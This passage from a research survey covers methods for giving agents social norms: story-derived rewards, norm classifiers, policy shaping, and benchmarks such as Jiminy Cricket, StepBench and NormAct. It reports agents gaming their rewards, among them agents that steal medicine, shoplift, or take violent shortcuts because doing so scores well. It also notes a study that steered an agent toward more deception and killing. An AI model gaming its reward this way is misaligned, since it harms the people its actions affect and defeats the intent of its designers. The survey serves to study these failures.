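The strictest threshold removed the police from the script because their actions matched none of the sentences about them. At 0.7, the matcher missed the police arriving and Sally taking money from the register, but the characters did both anyway, presumably because later events depended on them. At 0.6, the matcher assigned actions to events that had no real counterpart. For example, none of the 97 actions corresponds to *John sees Sally*, but the matcher had to credit whichever action scored above the threshold.

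Harrison and Riedl called a policy consistent if the events it completed matched one of the sequences used in training. All the policies trained on stories met that standard, including the one with the gun, though the researchers acknowledge that most people would find its behavior unnatural. The standard is too weak because it relies on the same matches as the reward. If the matcher counts showing a gun as seeing Sally, that action earns a reward and also counts as a completed event in the evaluation.

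### The method teaches whatever the script contains

The same algorithm, Quixote, trained one agent to pay for its medicine and another to rob a bank. According to Georgia Tech's press release, an agent earns rewards for acting like a story's protagonist instead of its antagonist. In the robbery stories, however, the protagonist is the robber, John. Some of those stories end with his arrest and conviction, but Quixote rewards the arrest like any other event that advances the plot.

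Riedl said in a comment on the work that Quixote had not learned "do not steal" but "simply prefers to not steal" after emulating its stories. The difference matters as soon as the rewards change, as they did when one event was missing. In remarks summarized by the National Academies, he also said that different cultures will need different agents, which raises the question of who decides.

Learning from behavior has the same weakness as learning from stories. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, illustrate it with an agent in a shop that sells a $30 trinket. The trinket is worth $60 to the agent, which loses a small amount for each moment in the shop and 100 points if caught shoplifting. Ignoring the small loss for time, buying gains 30 points and stealing gains 60 minus 100 times the chance of getting caught. Stealing is better whenever that chance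 is below 30%. A second agent that infers its values by watching the first will learn to shoplift.

### Norms that depend on the past

Arnold and colleagues criticize inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone's behavior and works out what reward would explain it. They mention Riedl and Harrison's stories only in passing, but their main technical objection applies to any method that turns norms into rewards, because whether an action is right often depends on what happened earlier.

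Their abstract example has three states and two norms, and can be illustrated with a restaurant. A robot waiter carries food from the kitchen through a corridor to the dining room, then returns the same way. In the corridor, it should turn toward the dining room if it came from the kitchen, and toward the kitchen if it came from the dining room. If its state records only that it is in the corridor, it cannot learn both norms from any reward based on that state. For any such reward, some fixed rule of one action per state does at least as well as every other policy. But any fixed rule is wrong on half the trips, and choosing at random does no better.

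They grant that adding the relevant history to the state would solve this, but see two problems. If the state includes everything the agent has ever done, the agent never meets the same state twice and can't generalize. If it includes only the morally relevant parts, something outside the learning method has to decide which parts those are.

Quixote's tree addresses the second problem because the stories determine which events the agent must remember. In the corridor example, the robot would be at a different node on each leg of its trip. How well this works depends on the stories, though. The tree has a node for *withdraw money* but none for taking money from the bank without permission, so if an agent did that, the tree would not record it.

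Arnold and colleagues prefer to state norms explicitly in a logical language and let the agent maximize its reward only among the actions that best satisfy them. In one of their examples, an agent on a small grid can reach either of two goals, but a rule forbids the closer one. The agent walks to the other, even though the forbidden goal may carry the higher reward. A rule against taking goods without paying would work the same way in a pharmacy, however long the queue. Someone still has to write the rule, and the program has to recognize what counts as paying, so event matching remains a problem.

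They also expect more of an agent than correct behavior. An agent that has learned to stand in line should be able to explain why, whether to get a ticket or because queues work that way, and to correct itself when something goes wrong. Quixote can do neither, because it has numbers attached to events and none of them refers to a reason.

### What stories leave between their events

Another objection, raised in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), is that stories may not contain enough detail to describe a complex activity such as driving a car.

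Harrison and colleagues rely on reinforcement learning to fill such gaps. This works in Pharmacy World, where the agent only has to cross some empty squares between leaving the bank and entering the pharmacy, and any route is acceptable. Driving from home to the pharmacy also leaves a gap between two events, but most driving norms apply during that gap, including how close to pass a cyclist, when to give way, and how fast to go near a school. An agent that filled the gap by minimizing the number of steps would break many of these norms. More detailed stories would help a little, but people rarely describe a drive turn by turn, and some of the norms apply throughout the drive, as silence does throughout a library visit.

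Stories therefore suit activities in which the important choices are the events themselves. Pharmacy World is a favorable test because a prescription errand is close to an ideal example.

### One story in place of many

*Story Shaping* (2023), by another team that included Riedl, needed only one story for each task. A program converts the story into a knowledge graph, which is a set of facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object. From "I drink coffee in the kitchen" it extracts *you, drink, coffee* and *you, in, kitchen*. As the agent plays a text game, it builds a similar graph of its own world and earns a bonus when it adds a fact that the story's graph also contains. The full reward is

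r′ = r + α rˢ + β rᵉ

where r is the game's own score, rˢ is the bonus for matching the story, rᵉ is a bonus for discovering anything new, and α and β set how much each bonus counts.

The story's graph deliberately leaves out the order of events, so an agent can ignore the coffee if the game has none and carry on with the rest. But this also discards information that a script would include, such as that paying comes before leaving. The agent has to learn by trial and error whether the order matters, and it will learn only the constraints that the game enforces.

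The researchers tested the method on three games about everyday routines, comparing agents with a story to otherwise identical agents without one. Both versions won equally often, in 95% to 100% of games.

| Game | Average steps, with and without a story | Average "commonsense score", with and without | Raters who saw more common sense with a story / without / no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting ready for work | 16.30 and 7.25 | 3.90 and 0.40 | 64% / 9% / 27% |
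| Buying clothes | 12.35 and 6.30 | 3.70 and 0.90 | 67% / 8% / 25% |
| Seeing a doctor | 19.15 and 14.30 | 6.70 and 0.70 | 54% / 23% / 23% |

The commonsense score is the total bonus the agent collected, so it was bound to rise in agents trained to collect that bonus. The ratings are better evidence, but they come from 30 people in total, and the difference for the doctor game was not statistically significant. Raters found the two versions about equally easy to understand.

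The extra steps also have little to do with norms that protect anyone. In a sample from the clothes game, both agents paid the staff before taking the clothes, and the agent with a story also examined the clothes and tried them on. In the game about getting ready for work, the stories added steps such as showering and eating breakfast. These steps make the agent seem more like a person, but the games did not test whether a story can stop an agent from cheating when it would gain by doing so.

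A further experiment confirmed that the content of the story affects how the agent behaves. The researchers wrote stories for four characters in a fantasy game: a thief, an adventurer, a thug and a bum. Raters watched two replays and tried to pick the agent trained on a given character's story. Between 58% and 73% chose correctly, and the thug was the easiest to recognize. The agents won every game, whichever story they had learned from.

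Stories written by ChatGPT also worked, although it had little information about the games. Its story for the clothes game included consulting the mall's directory, which the game didn't contain, but the agent managed with the rest of the story. Using ChatGPT removed most of the labor from the method, since a designer no longer needed 60 crowd workers or even one writer. It also meant that the script reflected whatever the language model had learned about how people behave.

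### ScriptWorld

Joshi, Ahmad and colleagues, in *ScriptWorld* (2023), built text games directly from DeScript, a collection of scripts. They used the ten activities whose steps annotators had already grouped into events. These include riding a bus, borrowing a library book and getting a haircut. They combined the descriptions of each activity into a graph of 373 to 544 nodes, and manually removed descriptions that made no sense or skipped most of the activity. The graph for planting a tree has about 10¹⁶ correct routes, and the graph for flying in an airplane has about 10³⁰.

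At each point the player chooses from a list of actions, only one of which is right. The others are steps from much earlier or later in the same activity. The player loses 1 point for a wrong choice, gets nothing for a right one, and gains 10 for finishing, so a perfect game scores 10. Five wrong choices in a row end the game. Designers can make the game harder by offering more choices, or easier by giving hints.

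Joshi and colleagues trained agents with four learning algorithms, using a small language model to represent the text. With two choices at each step and hints, every algorithm averaged about 9 or more on every activity. Without hints, three of the four scored badly, averaging between −10.02 and 1.50. The fourth, a recurrent algorithm that carries a memory of earlier steps, averaged between 6.32 for the haircut and 9.32 for the bus. Its advantage fits Arnold and colleagues' point about history, because the right next step in a script depends on which steps are already complete.

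ScriptWorld is a good test of whether an agent knows the order of steps in an activity, but every wrong answer in it is a legitimate step at the wrong time. The bus passenger, for example, can never slip in by the back door to avoid the fare. The agent also gains nothing by choosing wrongly, whereas in Pharmacy World stealing was wrong but saved time.

### From stories to judgments about actions

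These systems were built when an agent had to learn from scratch what happens at a pharmacy. Language models already contain this information, so the story collections and word-matching are largely obsolete. The reward calculations still apply to any agent that learns by maximizing a numerical reward, however much information it starts with.

*Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories* (2022) cites work on learning from stories as showing that agents can use rewards derived from narratives and behave more normatively than agents without them. The evidence supports this claim for errands that the stories describe completely, when events are matched correctly to actions. It doesn't extend to errands that no story covers, because Quixote needs a new tree for each activity.

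Riedl, Harrison and other colleagues next looked for an approach that would carry over from one task to another. In *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), they used children's stories that contrast good and bad behavior to try to give an agent a general sense of which actions are acceptable. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) presented the collection of comic strips behind that work.

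## Simulated agents steered by a learned judge of norms

An agent can apply what it learns from stories to different activities if it uses the stories only to learn which individual actions people accept and gets its task reward from another source. A norm classifier then rates each action the agent considers, whether the agent is at a pharmacy or a post office. Researchers call this classifier a normative prior when it provides information about what is acceptable before the agent has learned anything about its task.

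### Goofus and Gallant

*Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip that has run in the American children's magazine *Highlights* since the 1940s, shows two boys in everyday situations. Gallant always behaves well and Goofus always behaves badly, so each sentence can be labeled as good or bad behavior according to which boy it describes. *Learning Norms from Stories* uses 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, with the boys' names replaced by pronouns. It trains classifiers on half of the sentences and tests them on the other half.

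The best classifier, based on the language model BERT, labeled 90.8% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 81.8% for twenty people given the same task. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on hundreds of sentences from the same strip and could learn how its writers phrase bad behavior.

A judge for agents also has to work on other material, so the researchers tried two more sets of text. One came from *Plotto*, a 1920s handbook of plots for writers, and the other from fans' summaries of science fiction such as *Star Wars*. Crowd workers labeled the events, and the researchers kept only those the workers largely agreed on. The last column below shows how well a program would do by always giving the more common label, calculated from the published precision and recall.

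| Text | BERT, no retraining | XLNet, no retraining | Best after retraining on the new text | Always the same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Plotto* | 74.1% | 54.3% | 83.8% | about 74% |
| Science fiction | 65.0% | 73.1% | 87.4% | about 63% |

Transfer without retraining was therefore weak. BERT did no better on *Plotto* than a program that ignores the text, although it found about half of the events with the rarer label. XLNet, another language model, did better than BERT on science fiction but much worse on *Plotto*, so a designer with no labels for a new task couldn't know which model to choose. The follow-up paper from 2021 gives 83% and 85% for transfer without retraining, but scores that high appear in the original results only after retraining.

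The labels also measured different kinds of norms. The comic strip labels reflect an injunctive norm, because Gallant does what children ought to do. The crowd workers had to consider whether an event would be surprising in its context, which is closer to a descriptive norm. Even a classifier that had learned the comic strip perfectly would therefore label bad but unsurprising behavior differently from the crowd workers.

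In 2025 the researchers released the corpus with 819 of the pictures. A newly trained BERT classifier reached 94% on the text. A program that only detects positive or negative sentiment reached 62%, so the task requires more than recognizing sentiment. The release also labels each illustrated action with the principles it follows or violates, from a list of 27 that includes being responsible. Crowd workers agreed only moderately on these labels, so the researchers used the language model GPT-4o to choose two principles for each action. In a sample of 100, human reviewers accepted at least one of the two 93% of the time and both 61%.

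*The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* mentions a sentence that is hard for the classifier, in which a boy tells his father that he thinks he broke the camera and is sorry. Breaking the camera was wrong and confessing was right, but the classifier can give the sentence only one label.

### Changing the reward or changing the choice

A designer can add the judge's rating to the task reward, which is a form of reward shaping:

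r′ = r + β J(a)

In this formula, r is the task reward, J(a) is the judge's rating of action a, and β is the weight given to that rating. Suppose that bringing medicine home earns 10 points and each action loses 1. Buying it takes four actions (asking, paying, taking it and going home) and earns 6 points. Stealing it takes two and earns 8. The judge rates the theft −0.8 and everything else 0. If β is 2, stealing still scores higher than buying, with 6.4 points. If β is 5, stealing earns 4 points and buying scores higher. As with Quixote's rewards, the β needed depends on the queue. If the queue adds four steps, β has to be above 7.5 for buying to score higher.

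Policy shaping changes the probability of each action instead. In its simplest form, it multiplies the policy's probability π(a) by a rating between 0 and 1, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π′(a) = π(a) J(a) / Σ π(b) J(b)

The sum covers all the available actions b. At the pharmacy counter, this might give:

| Action | Policy's probability | Judge's rating | Product | New probability |
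|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grab the medicine | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Ask the pharmacist | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Wait | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

The designer no longer has to weigh the rating against the length of the queue, but the agent still steals about one time in seven. If the policy started with a 0.99 probability of grabbing the medicine, the same ratings would lower that probability only to 0.92. A designer can avoid this by banning every action rated below some threshold.

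The methods also differ in what the agent learns. An agent trained with a large enough penalty for stealing in its reward learns to avoid it. If the judge only adjusts the choices of an agent that has already learned its task, the learned policy still favors stealing, and the agent will steal once someone removes the judge.

### Three text worlds

*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* describes the first use of the comic-strip classifier to guide agents. Its formulas differ from the simple ones above. The classifier gives each action two raw scores, L₊ for acceptable and L₋ for unacceptable. One agent multiplied its task reward by L₊, and another by L₊ − L₋. The policy-shaping agent multiplied its policy's raw score for each action by L₊ − L₋ before turning the scores into probabilities.

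Multiplication causes problems with both the task reward and the policy's action scores. A kind act that earns no task reward gets no bonus, because any rating times zero is zero. The policy's raw scores can also be negative. If an action has a policy score of −2 and the judge's difference is −0.5, the product is 1, so the action's score rises even though both values are unfavorable. An action with the same policy score and a favorable difference of 0.5 gets −1, so it ranks below the first.

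The researchers built three small text worlds. To keep their own wording from influencing the classifier, they had crowd workers describe each action in a sentence.

- In Playground World, a child gets ready for a game, and can help teammates or interrupt them along the way.
- In Superhero World, the hero has to stop a bank robbery. Beating an informant and shooting the robbers is quicker than doing the informant a favor and persuading the robbers to surrender.
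- In Clerk World, a post office clerk earns points for stamping forms, and loses the chance to earn points for one form each time the clerk helps somebody.

All the agents reached the maximum task reward in the first two worlds. In Superhero World, an agent without the classifier learned the violent route because it was shorter. The two agents with multiplied rewards almost always took the peaceful route, while the policy-shaping agent took it less consistently. In Clerk World, only the policy-shaping agent helped people much, and it earned about 40% of the best task score. The two with multiplied rewards hardly helped anyone, as one would expect if helping earned no task reward to multiply.

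In Playground World, about 40% of the actions taken by two of the agents counted as normative. But the paper defines a normative action as any available action that isn't needed for the shortest route and doesn't cause failure, which, taken literally, includes interrupting a teammate.

The classifier's ratings raise further doubts about how much it contributed. These are its averages over the different wordings of each action:

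| Action | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 |
| Shoot the robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
| Get the robbers to surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 |
| Beat the informant | 0.266 | 0.290 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

The classifier rated going south as worse than beating an informant, and shooting the robbers as slightly better than getting them to surrender. The wording of the descriptions also affected what agents learned. The researchers trained one type of agent on three sets of descriptions of the same actions in Superhero World. It strongly preferred the peaceful actions with two of the sets, but learned a mixture of peaceful and violent ones with the third. These experiments show that a judge can change an agent's behavior, but this judge was too unreliable to trust with anything important.

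### Jiminy Cricket

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) used larger games for a harder test. These were 25 text adventures that Infocom published in the 1980s, in which players type commands such as "open window" and read what happens. Over six months, annotators went through more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and labeled every morally significant event as good or bad, for the player or for others, with a severity from 1 to 3. Murder, for example, scores 3 and theft scores 2. The labels don't depend on the player's reasons, so breaking into a house counts as bad even if the player does it to save someone.

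The games often reward bad behavior. Of the actions that earn points in expert players' solutions, 17.2% are labeled immoral. The labels were only for evaluating the agents, so the agents had to get their moral knowledge elsewhere.

The basic agent had a language model that proposed commands, and it learned which to choose by Q-learning, as Quixote's agents did. Hendrycks and colleagues added a norm classifier trained on a collection of everyday moral judgments, and changed each estimate Q(s, a) to

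Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − 10 if the classifier's immorality score for a is above a threshold

and left it alone otherwise. A penalty of 10 is so large that it effectively bans the action. For comparison, they also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each action judged immoral, and replacing the classifier with the games' own labels, which amounts to a perfect judge. Harm in this table is the total severity of the harm an agent did to others in one attempt.

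| Agent | Harm | Percentage of the game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| Reward penalty, learned judge | 2.15 | 3.68 |
| Near-ban, learned judge | 1.90 | 3.64 |
| Reward penalty, perfect judge | 1.26 | 3.64 |
| Near-ban, perfect judge | 0.13 | 3.52 |

The near-ban with a learned judge reduced harm by 39% and barely reduced progress. The paper's text gives the reduction in harm as 64%, which doesn't match its tables. With a perfect judge, harm nearly disappeared, so most of the harm that remained with the learned judge came from its mistakes. The learned judge received only the command, such as "I open window", without a description of the scene. On a hard test of moral judgments, it was right only 63.4% of the time.

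Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that policy shaping works better than reward shaping. But their experiment compared a near-ban with a penalty small enough that the game's reward for doing harm could exceed it. A larger penalty might have closed some of the gap. They also point out that changing the reward has the advantage of letting the judge take an action's consequences into account. A judge that rates commands in advance can't account for the fact that opening a particular valve will flood a room.

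These agents completed less than 4% of a game on average, from starting points spread throughout it. The experts' solutions, which contain few unnecessary immoral acts, still had a harm score of 14.12 for a complete game. An agent that could finish a game would therefore face many more conflicts between its reward and its judge.

### GALAD and the restricted choice

Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, applied the judge earlier. Their agent, GALAD, plays the same games, but its language model learns to avoid proposing harmful commands. This action filter takes effect before the agent starts learning the game.

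The judge was Delphi, a model with 11 billion parameters trained on 1.7 million moral judgments from several collections, including Social Chemistry 101 and Moral Stories. Running a model that size at every step of a game would have been too slow. Ammanabrolu and colleagues used it once, to rate commands in transcripts of other games, and then trained a model a hundredth of the size to propose commands. Each example counted in training in proportion to

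1 − P(bad | context, action)

where P is Delphi's probability that the action is bad in that scene. A command with a 90% chance of being bad counted for only a tenth as much as a harmless one. This judge at least saw some context, in the form of the game's last two descriptions.

GALAD's reported results were 4% better task performance and 25% less harm than strong rivals. Both percentages are relative, and they involve different rivals.

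| Agent | Percentage of the game completed | Harm | Harm per percentage point completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ban from 2021 | 3.39 | 1.48 | 0.44 |
| The same, with GALAD's additional transcripts | 3.62 | 2.16 | 0.60 |
| GALAD | 3.76 | 1.26 | 0.33 |

The 4% is the difference between 3.62 and 3.76, or about a seventh of a percentage point of game completion. The 25% is the fall in harm per percentage point completed, from 0.44 to 0.33. Harm itself fell by 15%, from 1.48 to 1.26. The harm scores here ignore severity, unlike those from 2021. The middle row is arguably the fairest comparison, because that agent learned to propose commands from the same transcripts as GALAD. GALAD did 42% less harm than that agent.

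Ammanabrolu and colleagues also compared a reward penalty with policy shaping in GALAD, using a smaller version of Delphi as the judge for both. With the penalty, completion dropped to 2.45% and harm rose to 1.53, while policy shaping made little difference. They argue that penalties force the agent to pursue two conflicting goals as it learns, and that restricting its options beforehand is easier.

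Crowd workers also checked 210 labeled scenes from the games. They agreed with the original label of good or bad 67% of the time, and with the exact label, including severity, 24% of the time. An agent could therefore lower its harm score without most people thinking it behaved better, or behave better in most people's judgment without lowering its score.

Restricting the agent's options has a drawback that these games hardly tested. If the filter never offers "break the window", the agent can't break it to rescue someone from a burning house, however large the reward. An agent that only loses reward for breaking the window could still do it to rescue someone, but it could also do it to get a bag of jewels. No penalty size would separate these cases unless the judge can distinguish them.

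### Judging actions or following a sequence

A script and a judge of single actions catch different mistakes. The comparison below assumes that the script lists the events required to collect a prescription and their order, and that the judge sees only a short description of each action.

| What the agent does | Script | Judge of single actions |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the medicine and walks out without paying | Detects the missing payment | Probably accepts "take the medicine" and "walk out" |
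| Leaves, then comes back to pay | Detects the wrong order | Accepts every action |
| Shoves another customer aside | Has no event for this | Probably rejects it |
| Picks up a bag that someone has dropped | Gives no credit | Probably approves |
| Returns a parcel at the post office | Doesn't apply | Rates each action as before |

The judge covers far more situations than scripts do, but it can overlook a missing step because no single action is wrong. *Learning Norms from Stories* acknowledges part of this problem, noting that whether an action is appropriate can depend on earlier events and that its classifiers ignore anything outside the sentence.

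A designer could give the judge a fuller description of each action. "Walk out with medicine you haven't paid for" describes the same action as "walk out", and any reasonable judge would reject it. But something has to track the payment and include it in the description. A script can do this for the activities it covers, much as Quixote's tree recorded which events had happened. The script could therefore track obligations while the judge rates whatever the script doesn't mention. None of the systems described here combined the two in this way.

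### What later systems have kept

Research has kept the idea of a separate judge, but now also applies it to agents that have finished training. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, trained a classifier for each of several kinds of bad behavior, such as killing and deception, and mixed its preferences with those of an agent trained only to score points in text games:

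π(a) = (1 − α) P_agent(a) + α P_judge(a)

The weight α ranges from 0, which uses only the agent's probabilities, to 1, which uses only the judge's. Averaging the two restrains the agent less than multiplying them can. At an α of 0.5, an action with zero probability under the judge keeps half of its original probability.

On ten games, the agent alone earned 29.7% of the available points and committed 62% more ethical violations than an agent choosing at random. With α at 0.5, violations fell to the random agent's level, but points fell to 15.6%. An older method, which penalized harmful actions during training, had a better trade-off between points and total violations. It earned 27.7% of the points with only 6% more violations than the random agent. The newer method did better on the behavior it targeted, reducing deception, for example, to 79% of the random agent's level, compared with 98%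 for the older method. It also lets a designer change the norms without hours of retraining for each game. Mujtaba and colleagues also used the same control in reverse to make a well-behaved agent deceive and kill more.

The Infocom games are still used to test language models. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gave models up to 500 commands per game and no separate judge. GPT-5 made the most progress (37.8% without hints) and had a harm score of 17.2. Grok 4 made less progress (31.2%) but had a higher harm score (30.4), so the amount of harm doesn't depend only on how much of a game a model explores. These scores can't be compared with those from 2021 because the attempts were longer and progress was measured differently. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*, harm in these games is one of six tests in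 the Center for AI Safety's index of risky behavior in leading models.

In that test the harm labels are used only to score the model afterwards. Nothing blocks a harmful command before the model sends it, so any restraint comes from the model's own training and instructions. Small classifiers like the one trained on the comic strip are also less of a source of moral knowledge than they were. For the 2025 release of *Goofus & Gallant*, GPT-4o supplied the principles, and the smaller models learned from its answers.

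## Tests of current models on everyday procedures and unstated norms

A language model that runs an errand without a separate judge needs to know the usual steps and follow the norms of the place even when nobody mentions them. Recent tests suggest that the best models are good at knowing the steps but much less reliable at following unstated norms.

### From GPT-2 to complete plans

A few years ago, language models could not reliably list the steps of everyday activities. In *What do Large Language Models Learn about Scripts?*, Sancheti and Rudinger (2021) asked three models for these steps, using 16 different wordings. Two of the models produced nothing usable. The third, GPT-2, listed serving a cake at the table before putting it in the oven.

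Training GPT-2 on the crowdsourced descriptions in DeScript improved its scripts considerably, as did using other models to delete irrelevant steps and sort the rest. On 14 activities new to the system, the researchers judged 77% of the steps relevant and 83% of neighboring relevant steps correctly ordered. Some mistakes were still basic. The steps for surfing the internet included renting a surfboard, and those for cleaning a flat included taking the flat to the bathroom and later putting it in the dryer.

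*StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 newer models on 6,885 wikiHow procedures, such as making cake flour from all-purpose flour or blurring the background of a video call. Five short tasks test different parts of a model's knowledge of a procedure, and in the sixth, the model writes the whole plan. The table gives the percentage of correct or acceptable answers for three of the models.

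| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the last step from four options | 75.7 | 78.8 | 21.6 |
| Choose a missing step from four options | 73.6 | 78.2 | 26.3 |
| Find the step that doesn't belong | 66.5 | 71.1 | 48.0 |
| Put shuffled steps in the reference order | 63.0 | 58.7 | 16.0 |
| Write the next step | 79.7 | 77.0 | 50.4 |
| Write the whole plan | 92.1 | 84.5 | 53.6 |

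For the last two tasks, a small model trained to imitate GPT-5's judgments checked for critical failures, the standard How2Everything also used. By that standard, GPT-5.6 Sol can write a workable plan for most everyday tasks.

Checking a plan seems to be harder for GPT-5.6 Sol than writing one. In the third task, the model had to find a step that had been replaced with one from another procedure on a similar topic, and it failed a third of the time. A model used to compare an agent's log with a script is therefore likely to miss some errors.

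Models may also have seen these wikiHow articles in training. Rahmani and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on 214 procedures published in 2026, adjusting for topic and length. The models chose steps and found wrong ones about as well as they had with the older articles, but the share of valid plans fell by 16 percentage points on average, and by about the same amount for GPT-5.6 Sol. Memorization of the older articles may explain the drop, but so may the newer articles' shorter goal statements (7.1 words on average, compared with 10.6), which give a planner less information.

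### How much of the ordering gap is real

GPT-5.6 Sol had the best ordering result, at 63.0%. It matched the reference order for 86.8% of procedures with two steps, but only 33.1% of those with nine or more. Yet the judge accepted 92.1% of the plans it wrote from scratch. A model that couldn't order nine given steps would be unlikely to write so many good plans, so part of the gap probably comes from the scoring.

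StepBench stores one order for each procedure and counts every other order as wrong, although Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that other orders can be valid. Sancheti and Rudinger made the same simplification earlier, and gave the example of a baker who can mix either the wet or the dry ingredients first.

In the pharmacy script worked out earlier, the customer may pay before or after taking the medicine, so a model that knew the script perfectly would still have to guess which order the reference used, and would lose the point about half the time. More generally, if a procedure has m acceptable orders and the model picks one at random, it matches the reference with probability 1/m. With three equally likely orders per procedure, a model that made no real mistakes would score about 33%. Two separate pairs of interchangeable steps allow four orders. The actual match rate is probably higher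 than 1/m, because steps that could go in any order often have a customary one, which both the model and the writer of the reference will tend to follow.

A second score measures how many edits it takes to turn the model's order into the reference, relative to the number of steps, with 100 for a perfect match. On procedures with nine or more steps, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 76.6. A third of its orders scored 100, so the others averaged about 65. In a list of nine, moving one step takes two edits and gives a score of 78. The orders that didn't match therefore typically had only one or two steps out of place. This pattern could come from steps that can be done in any order or from one real mistake per plan.

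Some of the reference procedures are also doubtful. GPT-4.1 trimmed the wikiHow procedures and sometimes reordered them. Three annotators checked 200 of the results, and a majority of the annotators approved only 81.5%. A few mismatches are formatting errors. In one configuration, the scoring program couldn't read 440 of Gemini 3 Flash's answers to the ordering task.

Interchangeable steps don't explain the differences between models, since they should lower every model's score by about the same amount. Llama 3.1 8B matched only 16.0% of the reference orders and must have made many real mistakes. The 14 configurations that Rahmani and colleagues tested also ranked almost the same by ordering as by valid plans (a rank correlation of 0.96).

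The 92.1% figure is also uncertain. In a sample of 200 plans, the judge accepted 84.8% of those in which most human annotators found no critical failure and 19.8% of those in which most found one. At those rates, it could accept at most 84.8% of any model's plans, so the rates can't be the same for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The published scores don't show how many of GPT-5.6 Sol's mismatches were harmless. For long procedures, most of them could have been. Annotators could find out by marking which pairs of steps need a fixed order, as the crowd workers did for proScript, and counting only violations of those pairs.

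### Goals reached and norms ignored

Even a perfect score on StepBench would be weak evidence that other people would accept the plan. GPT-4.1 prepared the references and was told to remove any step that wasn't strictly required for the task. Putting the mop away isn't required for a clean floor, so GPT-4.1 would probably have removed a step like that.

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models take such steps without being told. It used 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of 11 everyday tasks. In every scene, the agent can reach its goal in an acceptable or an unacceptable way, and something visible shows which is which. For example, an agent that needs directions sees two people deep in conversation and a third standing alone.

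GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro planned the actions. Each model received a first-person picture of the scene, a copy with the objects numbered, the goal, and a list of 18 possible actions, such as taking an object, speaking to someone or waiting. Each model could plan in up to three rounds, with a new picture after each round. Only actions counted, so a model got no credit for writing that it should be polite.

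The researchers ran every scene with three levels of guidance. In the road-crossing task, the agent has to reach a trash bin on the other side. With no guidance, the instruction gives only this goal. The second level adds a general request to follow traffic rules, and the third states the specific rule that the agent should use the crosswalk.

With no guidance, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of 1,650 trials but followed the norm in 24.7%. They did both in 20.3%. The most common outcome, in 779 trials, was reaching the goal but breaking the norm. Naming the category raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the rule raised it to 63.8%.

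| Task | Norm kept, no guidance | Norm kept, category named | Norm kept, rule stated | Norm and goal, no guidance | Norm and goal, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the crosswalk | 37.3 | 42.7 | 38.7 | 27.3 | 29.3 |
| Wait in the queue | 9.3 | 35.3 | 32.0 | 9.3 | 32.0 |
| Ask for directions without interrupting | 68.7 | 74.0 | 92.7 | 56.0 | 42.7 |
| Speak to the person in the way before taking a toy | 38.0 | 90.0 | 97.0 | 38.0 | 97.0 |
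| Walk up to someone before talking | 33.3 | 31.3 | 74.7 | 33.3 | 74.7 |
| Turn off the tap after washing hands | 21.3 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 16.7 | 38.7 |
| Put the mop back | 0.0 | 10.7 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |
| Wash the bowl after eating | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.7 | 0.0 | 36.7 |
| Stay out of a private bedroom | 0.7 | 16.7 | 71.3 | 0.7 | 47.3 |
| Ask for a drink instead of taking one | 56.0 | 93.3 | 100.0 | 34.0 | 59.3 |
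| Let an elderly companion sit first | 7.3 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 7.3 | 49.3 |
| All tasks | 24.7 | 43.9 | 63.8 | 20.3 | 50.6 |

The clearest sign that models can know a norm without acting on it is that their behavior changes when a prompt names the general category of norm. A model told to follow traffic rules still has to work out that they apply to crosswalks, and a model reminded about courtesy or privacy has to work out what that requires in the scene. When such a reminder changes what a model does, the model must already have had most of the knowledge it needed.

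The failures didn't all have the same cause. Agents hardly improved at crossing the road even when the instruction mentioned the crosswalk, so ignorance of the norm can't be the main problem there. The list of available actions may contribute, since an agent moves by naming an object to walk to and can't specify a route.

The mop and bowl tasks differ from the earlier cases because the norm concerns something to do after reaching the goal. A trial ends when the model treats the task as complete, and a model that takes "clean the floor" literally stops while still holding the mop. A script could help directly in these cases, because it can include putting the mop back as a required step. Zhao and colleagues tested rules and reminders but not scripts, so their experiment doesn't show whether a script would have worked better than the stated rule, with which the mop was put back in half of the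 trials.

### When keeping the norm costs the goal

Stating the rule made models more likely to keep the norm but fail to do what the user had asked. This happened in 4.4% of trials with no guidance, 9.4% when models were given the category and 13.2% when they were given the rule.

In the task about asking for directions, telling agents not to interrupt people who were talking raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of trials in which the agent got directions without interrupting fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. Many agents apparently asked nobody, although a person standing alone was available to ask. Similarly, every agent that was given the rule about other people's belongings left the drinks alone, but only 59.3% asked their host for one, which was all the goal required.

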